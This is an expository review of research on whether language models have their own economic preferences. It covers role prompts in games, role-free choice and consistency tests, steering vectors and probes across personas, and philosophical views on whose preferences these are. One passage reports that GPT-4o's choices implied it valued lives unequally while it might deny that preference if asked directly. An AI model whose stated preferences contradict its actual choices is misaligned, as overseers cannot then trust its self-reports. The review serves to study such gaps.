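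Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each played the game 1,000 times. Their choices differed significantly from people's, and most of the advanced models usually asked for 19 or 20. The models probably couldn't rely on memory, because they could almost never reproduce the game's instructions when asked. They reproduced the instructions of a better-known game that tests the same kind of reasoning at least 75% of the time.

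Gao and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 to play as a "rational" or a "human" player changed its answers substantially but did not make them more human. They also collected the age, religion, income and other characteristics of 143 Americans and gave these to the models as personas, but the answers became neither more varied nor more human. They warn that someone who picks a role or a language without much thought may mistake the result for the model's "true" behaviour. The same warning applies to a consistency score obtained under a single role.

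Some failures came from misunderstanding the rules. Claude 3 Opus sometimes explained its choice as if asking for one shekel more, instead of one less, would earn the bonus. Choices based on such a misreading are weak evidence of the model's preferences or the role's.

### Agents built from a theory

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, answer that the personas were the problem, because age or religion does little to predict how many steps ahead a person thinks in this game. They argue that a prompt should instead describe whatever drives the choice, and that researchers should test the prompt on games they did not use to select it.

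The paper uses a dictator game to explain why the second step is needed. An agent told to offer between \$6 and \$9 at random might perfectly match human offers when there is \$20 to share, but it couldn't follow that instruction with only \$5. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" can apply to either amount.

For the shekel game, they wrote ten prompts, most of which described how many steps ahead the agent thinks, and chose the mixture that best matched the original 108 people. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.7 for GPT-4o without a role and 0.3 for the mixture. On two variants of the game that they had not used to choose the mixture, it fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

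Irrelevant roles did much worse. The best mixture of historical figures was 89% Julius Caesar, and it barely improved on the model without a role. Agents told to always pick a particular number matched the original data perfectly but failed on both variants.

The winning mixture also shows that acting like a human can be very different from acting rationally. One of the ten prompts, "You are Homo Economicus", received a weight of zero. The most useful prompt, with a weight of 47%, told the agent that it varies between thinking one, two and three steps ahead. An agent following this instruction may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and this assigned inconsistency helped the mixture match people.

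Manning and Horton then generated 883,320 new games by varying the range of numbers, the bonus and the rules. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play them. On average, the mixture gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o without a role did. It also beat the standard equilibrium prediction from game theory by a factor of 1.38 and an established model of limited human reasoning by a factor of 1.48. Because the sample was random, the result should hold for the other generated games.

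This is strong evidence that well-chosen roles can help predict people's choices, at least in games like these. The result may not extend to shopping or saving, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) counts the validation of simulated experiments among the open problems in causal inference. Even when a prompt about fairness improves predictions, Horton and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that people choose by the same principle.

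### What a faithfully followed preference shows

The mixtures from the dictator games provide some useful evidence about the models. For each model, the table compares its tendency without an endowment to the mixture shares that made its agents behave most like people.

| Model | With no endowment | Share told to care about the total | Share told to care about fairness | Share told to care about own payoff |
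|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | More selfish | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | Favours the total | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Favours the total | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | Favours the total | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The shares describe the mixture of agents used to imitate a human population, so the 0.56 for Claude doesn't mean that Claude is 56% selfish. The shares are strikingly similar across models. Llama was the most selfish model by default, yet its mixture had slightly fewer selfish agents than the others. Once the prompt assigned a preference, the models behaved almost alike despite their different defaults.

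A model that faithfully follows an assigned preference shows that it can represent the preference and work out which option best satisfies it. The same model can do this for preferences that contradict each other. When Claude maximizes its own payoff under one prompt and the total payoff under another, at most one of these can be what it would choose unprompted, and its obedience to the prompts doesn't show which, if either.

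*Homo silicus* is useful because language models can follow many different rankings of the same options. But Abels and colleagues found that models followed extreme preferences more accurately than finely balanced ones.

Failures to follow a role may reveal more about the model, but they are hard to interpret. When Llama and DeepSeek didn't leave both players with nothing, a default tendency to avoid destroying money may have overridden the instruction. But the prompt asked for "fairness", and many people wouldn't call it fair to take everything from everyone. Repeating the game with "You only want both players to receive the same amount" would help show whether the models failed to follow the preference or interpreted "fairness" differently.

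## Choices measured without an assigned economic role

Leaving the role out of the prompt is the most direct way to learn what a model chooses by default. Budget experiments have rarely done this, and Wang, Yao and colleagues asked for a human decision maker even in their persona-free baseline. Most evidence from prompts without a role comes from a simpler task, in which a model repeatedly picks one of two options. Researchers look for cycles and other contradictions among the answers, so their scores aren't comparable with a CCEI.

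### Reading a preference from one letter

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster showed twelve models pairs of investment portfolios and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each prompt began "You have two options for your annual financial portfolio" and gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The model had to reply with only A or B, and the prompt ended "I choose Option", so the letter would normally come next. The printed prompts don't mention an occupation, a goal or a standard of rationality.

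A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the model writes that token with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s for people whose choices are partly random. In their version, each option has a fixed utility $u_i$ plus some noise,

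$$U_i = u_i + \tau \varepsilon_i,$$

and the person takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that the two descriptions match when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below $\varepsilon$ is $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. For any given $\varepsilon_i$, the chance that option $i$ beats all the others is a product of such terms. Averaging over $\varepsilon_i$, with the substitution $t = e^{-\varepsilon_i}$, gives

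$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(u_j - u_i)/\tau},$$

which is the first formula rearranged.

An economist studying people has to infer their utilities from their choices. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly for seven of the twelve models, which were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they asked the same questions many times and estimated the utilities from the answers.

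The equivalence between logits and utilities is exact but trivial, because it holds for every token a model writes. When a model completes a sentence about the capital of France with "Paris", nobody would call that token's logit a preference for Paris. Treating logits as utilities makes sense only if they behave like utilities when the options change.

### Six checks

Buchanan and Foster tested this with six checks, each scored from 0 to 1.

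| Check | What a consistent chooser does | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Ranks X above Z after ranking X above Y and Y above Z | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
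| Reflexivity | Gives A and B equal probability when they name the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models ranked portfolios consistently, with every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.857) scoring at least 0.957 for transitivity. They did much worse on tests where a change to the menu should have made no difference. Several put almost all their probability on one letter even though both letters stood for the same portfolio.

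Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. But to measure how often order decided a choice between different portfolios, they also showed the open-weight models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs designed to be about equally attractive. Order therefore had the most effect on choices that would have to depend on a preference.

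The independence score is $2/(1+F)$, where $F$ is the factor by which the third portfolio changes the odds between the other two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2. Llama's better score may reflect weaker responses to the portfolios rather than steadier preferences. Gemma's logits responded almost 40 times as strongly to differences between portfolios, and a model that hardly distinguishes its options has little preference for a third option to change. When Buchanan and Foster trained copies of one model to have the same attitude to risk but stronger responses, the independence score fell from 0.948 to 0.496.

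### How much risk the models accept

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive $\beta$ means that the chooser dislikes risk. They averaged over both orders of each pair, which cancels any fixed bonus for being listed first.

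Every model had a positive $\beta$, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. A chooser takes the riskier one if

$$\beta < \frac{12 - 5}{544 - 125} \approx 0.0167,$$

so all twelve fitted functions favour it. If its standard deviation rises to 30%, the threshold falls to about 0.0076. Ministral 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 would then switch to the safer portfolio, and the other nine would not.

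These predictions don't account for the order of the options. In the original pair, Llama 3.1 8B's estimates give the riskier portfolio an advantage of only 0.12 logits, while being listed first adds 0.17 on average, so the model would probably choose whichever portfolio came first. Qwen 3 14B has a larger bias toward the first option, 1.4 logits, but its estimates favor the riskier portfolio by 3.5, so it should choose that portfolio in either order.

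The estimates also depended on wording. Buchanan and Foster tried two other versions of the prompt on the open-weight models, one with lightly changed sentences and one that set out the numbers as a compact list. With the compact list, Llama 3.1 8B's $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015. At that value, the model is almost indifferent to risk and would take the 12% return even with a standard deviation of 55%. The drop in $\beta$ is sixtyfold, whereas the twelve models under the original wording differed by less than a factor of four. Ministral 3's estimate also fell by more than half under both new versions. Gemma 4's estimate was much steadier, between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three versions.

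Asking four open-weight models for an explanation before the answer increased the effect of position and moved the estimates of $\beta$ in different directions. The main experiment used only models that answer without reasoning, some of them from 2024, so newer reasoning models may well behave differently.

### Training a preference into the default

Buchanan and Foster also gave Llama 3.1 8B a chosen attitude to risk by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its internal weights with further training. For each pair of portfolios $m$, they calculated the logit gap that a chooser with the target $\beta^*$ would have. In outline, the training then reduced the average squared difference between that gap and the model's own gap $\Delta z_m$,

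$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\Delta z_m - \kappa(\Delta\mu_m - \beta^*\Delta R_m)\right]^2,$$

where $R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2$, $\Delta$ marks the difference between the two portfolios, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly utility affects the logits. Further terms penalized the model for reacting to the order of the options or to an irrelevant third one.

On pairs the model had not seen in training, a target of 0.0001 produced an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their reported standard errors, each target is more than three standard errors from its estimate. The differences are still small, at about 13% and 1%. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to above 0.98 in both versions. Independence improved in the nearly risk-neutral version but fell from 0.920 to 0.800 in the more cautious one.

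The prompt still contained no role, but after training the model's answers reflected a preference that two economists had picked for it. Leaving the role out of a prompt therefore doesn't rule out an assigned preference, because training can also put one in the weights. That preference will look like a default to anyone who doesn't know about the training.

### Ranking kayaks, jobs and asteroid strikes

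Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied choices about a wider range of subjects than portfolios. They asked 23 models to compare 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike. Their prompt presented two outcomes as observations about the world and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It assigned no role and allowed only A or B as an answer.

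They gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, and chose the values that best fitted the model's answers. The predicted probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Phi(d/s), \qquad d = m_x - m_y, \qquad s^2 = v_x + v_y,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If the fitted utilities also predict answers left out of the fit, one ranking describes the choices well.

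The fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, became rarer. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in one out of four sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

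This is good evidence that capable models can give orderly answers without being told to be rational. But two features of the measure make it easier for a model to look consistent. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always replied A would appear indifferent rather than biased. Many of the comparisons are also easy, since almost any sensible ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid strike.

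A model's default preferences can look different in a long series of comparisons than in its answer to a direct question. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright.

### Small improvements that lower a model's preference

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made the comparisons harder. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* set and wrote six variations of each, three worse and three better, to form a seven-step ladder. After checking the ladders with people and another language model, they kept 100. They then used the same role-free question to compare every step with 30 outside statements.

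If a model prefers a statement to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version to that same alternative. The share of trials in which it picks the ladder statement should therefore never fall from one step to the next. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the curves met this standard, even though the models agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time when they compared the steps directly.

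The scores didn't rise steadily with size, as the three versions of GPT-5.4 show.

| Version | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that more capable models aren't automatically more coherent.

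Under their standard, a single dip fails the whole curve, even if the model still prefers the ladder statement at both steps, picking it 80% of the time at one and 70% at the next. But a completely flat curve passes, so a model that rejected every ladder statement would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its curves were unusually flat, and it had the smallest share with a significant trend. Some of its score may therefore come from ignoring the improvements.

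Even so, many of the dips were probably real reversals, because Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually chose one side nearly all the time. The result also conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a score of 59.5% would mean a dip at about one step in twelve. Neighbouring steps are close in value, whereas three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart. A model can rank distant options reliably and still choose inconsistently between close ones, as the open-weight models did when the order of two similar portfolios determined their choice.

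Andrews calls the strength of the link between coherence and capability "contested" because of the ladder results. More recent evidence supports the link, at least across a wide range of models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them start on the task they picked. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Greater capability may well produce a clearer overall ranking without the fine ordering that the ladders require.

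### Moral choices under GARP

One study without a role does use GARP. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models how far they agreed with five moral statements, such as that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, a model had to pick one of 100 combinations of answers. Each round limited the choice to a different list, much as prices limit what a shopper can buy. The prompt asked for the option that "best fits your preferences".

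Only seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers. About two would pass that test by luck, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven. The seven included Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, which counts somewhat against the idea that consistency comes with capability. The seven models' estimated ideal answers were all near the middle of the scale, so a model might have done well by looking for the most neutral combination, without any developed moral view.

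These scores are much weaker than GPT-3.5's near-perfect results as a "human decision maker". Choosing among 100 combinations of five answers is far harder than dividing 100 points between two goods, so the difference should not be attributed to the role.

Mistral Medium picked an option but added, "This is just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences". When other models refused to answer, Seror repeated the request up to two more times and left the round blank if they still refused.

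### Can a prompt contain no role?

None of these prompts assigned the model a role, but most of them implied one. All three wordings in Buchanan and Foster's experiment included the phrase "annual financial portfolio", which implies an investor. Their prompts did not instruct the models to be rational or cautious, which is an improvement on the investor prompts that Bini and colleagues used. But the estimates can't show how the models would treat the same numbers in a lottery or a medical decision.

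Some outcomes in *Utility Engineering* cause a similar difficulty. One is "You become a fry cook at McDonald's." A language model can't take that job, so it has to answer as if it were a person who could, or choose between events that make no sense for it. The prompt doesn't specify which, and different models may do different things. Outcomes such as a fall in global poverty avoid the problem because they don't happen to "you".

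Choices between tasks also don't require a model to imagine a role, such as investor or fry cook, because it can actually do the tasks. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all of their 20 models preferred questions that called for the kind of text they write when given a free choice, and that all of them tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. However, developers had trained these models to be assistants.

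The Assistant, the character the model is trained to play, is the hardest part of the role to remove, because an experimenter can't avoid it just by deleting a line from the prompt. For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster began the assistant's reply with "I choose Option", so the letter completed a sentence in the Assistant's voice. Whether the Assistant's preferences count as the model's own is a philosophical question.

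Ajayi and colleagues included one model without the Assistant, a version of GLM-4.5 that had completed just the first stage of training. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. Some of this gap may come from the measurement, because the researchers used the unfinished model's token probabilities, which register tiny dips that a count of 20 answers would miss. Such a model also continues a text in whatever voice seems likely, so it may still answer as a character, such as an imagined writer. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that orderly preferences come from training the model to be the Assistant.

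If the Assistant would normally decline to state a preference, as Mistral Medium did, a prompt that accepts only A or B measures what it picks when it can't decline. Adding "no preference" as a third answer would show how often the forced choice affects the answer, and would help distinguish indifference from a habit of picking the first letter.

For many practical purposes, the relevant default is how a model chooses for somebody else. A user who asks an AI agent to invest some savings may not mention risk, so the agent has to decide how much to take. According to Buchanan and Foster, experiments by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra in 2025 show that such omissions have real consequences. When many agents trade in the same market, the attitude to risk they bring to incomplete instructions affects how the market allocates resources. Buchanan and Foster present their own work as measuring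 that attitude. But their prompt refers to "your" portfolio, not a client's, and an assistant may be more careful with a client's money or ask the client a question first.

Researchers can still follow Andrews's rule of one role per batch by treating the default Assistant as a role and giving it its own batch. The prompts in that batch should vary everything that might suggest another role, by presenting the same returns and risks as a portfolio, a lottery and a choice for a client, each in several wordings and both orders. If $\beta$ stayed about the same throughout, researchers could reasonably call it the model's default attitude to risk. If $\beta$ were stable within each setting but differed between settings, the settings would be working much like role prompts. Llama 3.1 8B would fail on the change of wording alone. Gemma 4 has passed that part, so it would be a good model to try next.

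## Evidence from inside the model

When a model plays an investor and then a child, it may evaluate the options with the same internal mechanism both times or with a different one for each role. Either could produce a perfect CCEI in both roles, so researchers can't tell which is happening from the choices alone. With an open-weight model, they can also examine the model's internals. Its consistency scores are evidence about the model if one internal signal drives its choices under every role, but about the role if each role has a separate signal.

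At each token, a language model holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. A probe is a formula that predicts something from those numbers, usually a weighted sum

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, and researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the predictions accurate. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. Steering tests for use. Researchers add a multiple of some list of numbers, such as $w$, to the activations while the model runs, and check whether its choices change. They call such a list a vector or a direction.

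### Steering attitudes to risk and sharing

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in Gemma-2-9B's activations that controls risk-taking. The model made 3,000 choices between gambles that paid \$0, \$50 or \$100 with varying probabilities. Each gamble it chose was then paired with a new random one, so gambles it tended to choose stayed in play longer. The researchers used these choices to score how strongly the model preferred each gamble, and found weights that predicted the score from the activations.

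Pushing the activations along these weights made the model more likely to choose the risky option in four well-known gambles, such as an 80% chance of \$4,000 against a sure \$3,000, and pushing the other way made it less likely. The same vector also changed the model's risk ratings of 150 activities, including bungee jumping. A vector made by contrasting words like "danger" and "safety" had little effect on the model's choices in the gambles.

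These are economic choices, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test any roles. The direction may not be specific to risk. A gamble with a 99% chance of \$100 carries little risk and is presumably very attractive, so a score for appeal mixes tolerance for risk with a liking for money. Steering along the direction might simply make gambling sound better.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) steered how much language models share in the dictator game. They compared a model's activations under "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and used the difference as a steering vector. The prompts disguised the game as a currency trade, but the vector also changed offers in the ordinary version. Steering toward the rational prompt moved offers toward zero, and steering toward the fair prompt moved them toward an equal split. Even Gemma 3,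 which offered nothing by default, made more equal offers at extreme steering strengths.

How much dislike of inequality did this remove? Cook and colleagues describe a player who offers a share $p$ of the money by

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha \max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta \max(2p-1,\,0),$$

where $\alpha$ is the dislike of ending up with more than the other player and $\beta$ the dislike of ending up with less. Below an equal split, offering another 1% of the money costs the player 1% and shrinks the gap by 2%, so it's worthwhile only if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. Apart from random variation in the answers, the best offer jumps from nothing to half as $\alpha$ passes that point.

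Without steering, most estimates of $\alpha$ were between about 1.5 and 3.7. The best offer drops from half to nothing when $\alpha$ falls below 0.5, so a vector would have to cut even the lowest of these estimates by two-thirds to cause that drop. The offers can't show how far below 0.5 $\alpha$ fell, and they would hardly reflect a large change that left it above 0.5.

Steering was less reliable when the models had to decide whether to accept a job or wait for a better offer. A vector for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's estimated patience over a wide range but left Gemma 3's almost unchanged. Cook and colleagues suspect that some preferences are spread too widely through a model for one vector to capture.

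They also tried 60 detailed personas, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas. The choice of persona and its position in the prompt together explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's dictator offers, but no more than 6% in six other models. The personas don't specify how to share money, whereas the prompts used to create the vector do, so the comparison doesn't show that internal steering is generally stronger than a role prompt.

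### Vectors made from roles

A vector made from two roles can affect a model even when the prompt assigns it no role. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2023 budget experiment, told Llama 3.1 8B to be a "generous decision maker" or a "selfish decision maker". The model gave away 49.1% of its money in the generous role, 22.1% in the selfish role, and 46.4% when the prompt assigned no role.

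They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the activations into many features, few of them active at once. From the features that differed most consistently between the two roles, they selected about 300 that were relatively active on reasoning problems. Copying the selfish role's values for these features into the generous role lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with an equal number of features chosen at random from the remaining candidates lowered it by only 0.6 points.

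Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a vector and applied it without a persona. In a game where a player can send money to a partner who may return more, the model normally sent 16.4%. Steering toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making every number larger or smaller.

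This is evidence against the idea that each role uses an entirely separate mechanism, because features that distinguish the roles also affect choices when the prompt assigns no role. But the vector may carry little more than the meaning of "generous" and "selfish", in which case adding it is much like adding the word to the prompt. The vector that Cook and colleagues built from "rationally optimizing agent" has the same problem. Both results show that a concept can change the model's choices when researchers insert it, but the model may not normally rely on that concept when choosing how much to share.

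Researchers make "persona vectors" for character traits in much the same way. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they average the activations for two contrasting groups of responses and take the difference. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applied an altruism vector to a model playing the dictator game, and average giving rose from \$15 to as much as \$55 out of \$100. But strong steering away from altruism also increased the offers, and at high strengths the model's reasoning sometimes didn't match its choice. Results at such strengths may reflect disrupted computation more than a preference.

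Role prompts can disrupt choices too. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), Chen, Didisheim and colleagues compared telling Gemma-2-9B to be more risk-averse with directly increasing a feature for risk aversion. The model had to choose between two equally risky projects, one worth more than the other. As the instruction became stronger, the model eventually switched to the less valuable project, which risk aversion can't justify. It never switched when the researchers increased the feature instead.

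The instruction had also changed many unrelated features, including one for capital budgeting, which became less active. Direct steering has fewer side effects partly because it starts by changing only the chosen feature. Even so, the experiment shows that a mistake under a role prompt needn't come from the preference the prompt was meant to assign.

### One probe under seven characters

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested directly whether different roles share a preference signal. They had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. With no persona in the prompt, they estimated a utility for each task and trained a probe to predict it. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of tasks it had not seen.

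They then gave the model six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. A probe that only predicted the Assistant's tastes would still do fairly well for any persona with similar tastes, so Gilg and colleagues compared each result with the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the persona's.

For Kross, that correlation was −0.146, but the probe's predictions correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.243. The probe beat the comparison for all six personas. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the seven characters and tested it on the other six, and the probe beat the comparison in all 42 combinations.

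The Assistant's vector also steered the other personas' choices. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the personas chose the first task about 95% of the time on average. Swapping the addition and subtraction reduced this to about 5%.

This is good evidence that the characters share part of a signal, but they could still have different preferences. If a role added the same numbers to the activations for every task, the weighted sum would shift by the same amount for each task, and the tasks' ranking would stay the same. Kross's ranking is very different from the Assistant's, so if the same weights apply to both, the role must change how the model represents individual tasks. The weights $w$ could be a fixed part of the model while the activations $h$ depend on the role.

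A consistency score would then depend on both the model, which would supply a common way of turning evaluations into choices, and the role, which would affect which options the model evaluates highly. A high score could show that this process works reliably without showing that the model has one set of preferences underlying all its roles. Gilg and colleagues looked specifically for a pull toward the Assistant's preferences and found no clear evidence of one.

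The probe seems to track what the current character would favour. For the Assistant, it scored harmless responses 4.52 points above harmful ones, while for Kross it scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. A similar probe trained on a separate network that represents the content of text did not reverse its ranking, which makes it less likely that the wording alone explains the reversal. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank under Kross but did not reverse.

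Steering made Kross choose helpful tasks when the researchers applied the vector to those tasks. If the vector only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, steering should always push Kross toward harm. It is harder to rule out that the vector marks a task as the one to do, whatever the character thinks of it. That would explain why steering works under every role, though it would not by itself explain why the unsteered probe predicts what Kross likes. Gilg and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out.

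### How much do the roles share?

A correlation of 0.243 means that the Assistant's probe accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. Other personas were easier to predict, but the probes still partly reflected the preferences of the persona they were trained on. Across pairs of personas other than the Assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona making the choices and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. An earlier version of the paper's abstract called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". The current version says that "some preference information transfers", which fits these figures better.

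Training the probe on four personas instead of one raised its average correlation for a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71, with the total number of training tasks fixed at 2,000. The personas may therefore have more in common than a probe trained on only one of them can detect.

The results were weaker outside Gemma. The steering method that worked well on Gemma had no comparable effect on Qwen. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. Fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain this, because a probe trained on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B beat the comparison for all eleven fine-tuned characters. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate, but with only one larger model, it's hard to separate the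 effect of size from other differences.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also found that the representation of a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona, and that these differences affect how well probes and steering work. There could still be a shared component, but these results make it unlikely that a single signal works equally well under every role.

The roles in economic experiments may share more with the Assistant than Kross does. When Lu and colleagues mapped the activations of their 275 characters, the default Assistant was near one end of the main direction of variation, close to investor-like roles such as analyst and consultant. Gemma 2 showed almost the same pattern before its assistant training, so that training probably didn't create it. But the map is based on how models answer general questions in character, so two roles could be close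 on it and still differ in how much risk they accept.

Gilg and colleagues' method could test this with budget tasks. Researchers would train a probe on the bundles a model chooses without a role, then see whether it predicts the model's choices in the role of a rational investor. But if the investor's choices were almost identical to the default ones, a probe that tracked only the default preferences would predict them nearly perfectly. The experiment would also need a role with clearly different tastes, such as a reckless gambler, to show whether the signal changes with the role.

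## Arguments about whether a role's preferences belong to the model

Even if several roles share an internal signal, that does not establish whose preferences the signal expresses. An investor's caution might belong to the investor character, the language model, the Assistant that agreed to play an investor, or nobody. Philosophers and AI researchers have defended versions of all these answers, and the experiments fit some better than others.

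### Preferences that belong to a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, attribute preferences only to characters. They distinguish the simulator, meaning the language model and the procedure that picks each next word, from the characters it can produce. A character can appear to have preferences if the model plays it convincingly, but the simulator has none of its own, and there is no true voice behind the characters: "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, a perfect CCEI under an investor prompt describes the investor character, and perhaps how well the model plays it.

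Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions to illustrate how a language model plays a character. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a model only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits. They think characters work the same way. The conversation narrows the range of possible characters, but the model never commits to one.

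Researchers could run the same test on a budget task by having a model play an investor for ten rounds, then regenerating its eleventh answer many times. If only the earlier answers constrain the investor's taste for risk, the new answers should vary among the many choices that fit them. The 2023 runs of GPT-3.5 seem to be evidence against this, since a hundred runs as a "human decision maker" behaved almost like one chooser. But the main experiment used a temperature of 0, which hides this variation.

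Shanahan and colleagues also limit their account to base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The economic experiments mostly used assistant-trained models, and some of those models' tendencies persisted when the role changed. Most of the human-like biases that Bini and colleagues found remained under the rational-investor prompt. In the study by Abels and colleagues, personas with extreme preferences sometimes drifted toward the model's default.

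A defender of the role-play view can call this bad acting. Marks and colleagues explain models' stranger mistakes in a similar way. An author who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. This explanation works well for missing knowledge but less well for a drift toward one particular preference, because if an author's misers keep giving money away, readers may reasonably suspect that the author likes generosity.

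### Wants as the best explanation of behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if that hypothesis explains its behaviour well. Interpretationists therefore don't look behind the behaviour for an owner of the desires. On this view, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version of this view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) and regard such desires as real, much as tectonic plates are real because the best theory of geology needs them.

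Revealed preference theory makes it too easy for interpretationists to attribute preferences to a model. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits any choices that satisfy GARP, so the fact that one exists is not evidence that it best explains them. A habit of dividing points in proportion to the returns probably explains GPT-3.5's choices better than a desire for dollars does, so an interpretationist can accept the model's near-perfect consistency scores and still doubt that it wanted the money.

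A model's choices across several roles may be best explained by a desire that no single role reveals. If a model buys meat in the role of a meat-lover and vegetables in the role of a vegetable-lover, a desire to follow the prompt explains both sets of purchases. That desire explains much less when the role is only "human decision maker", because many different choices would fit the role.

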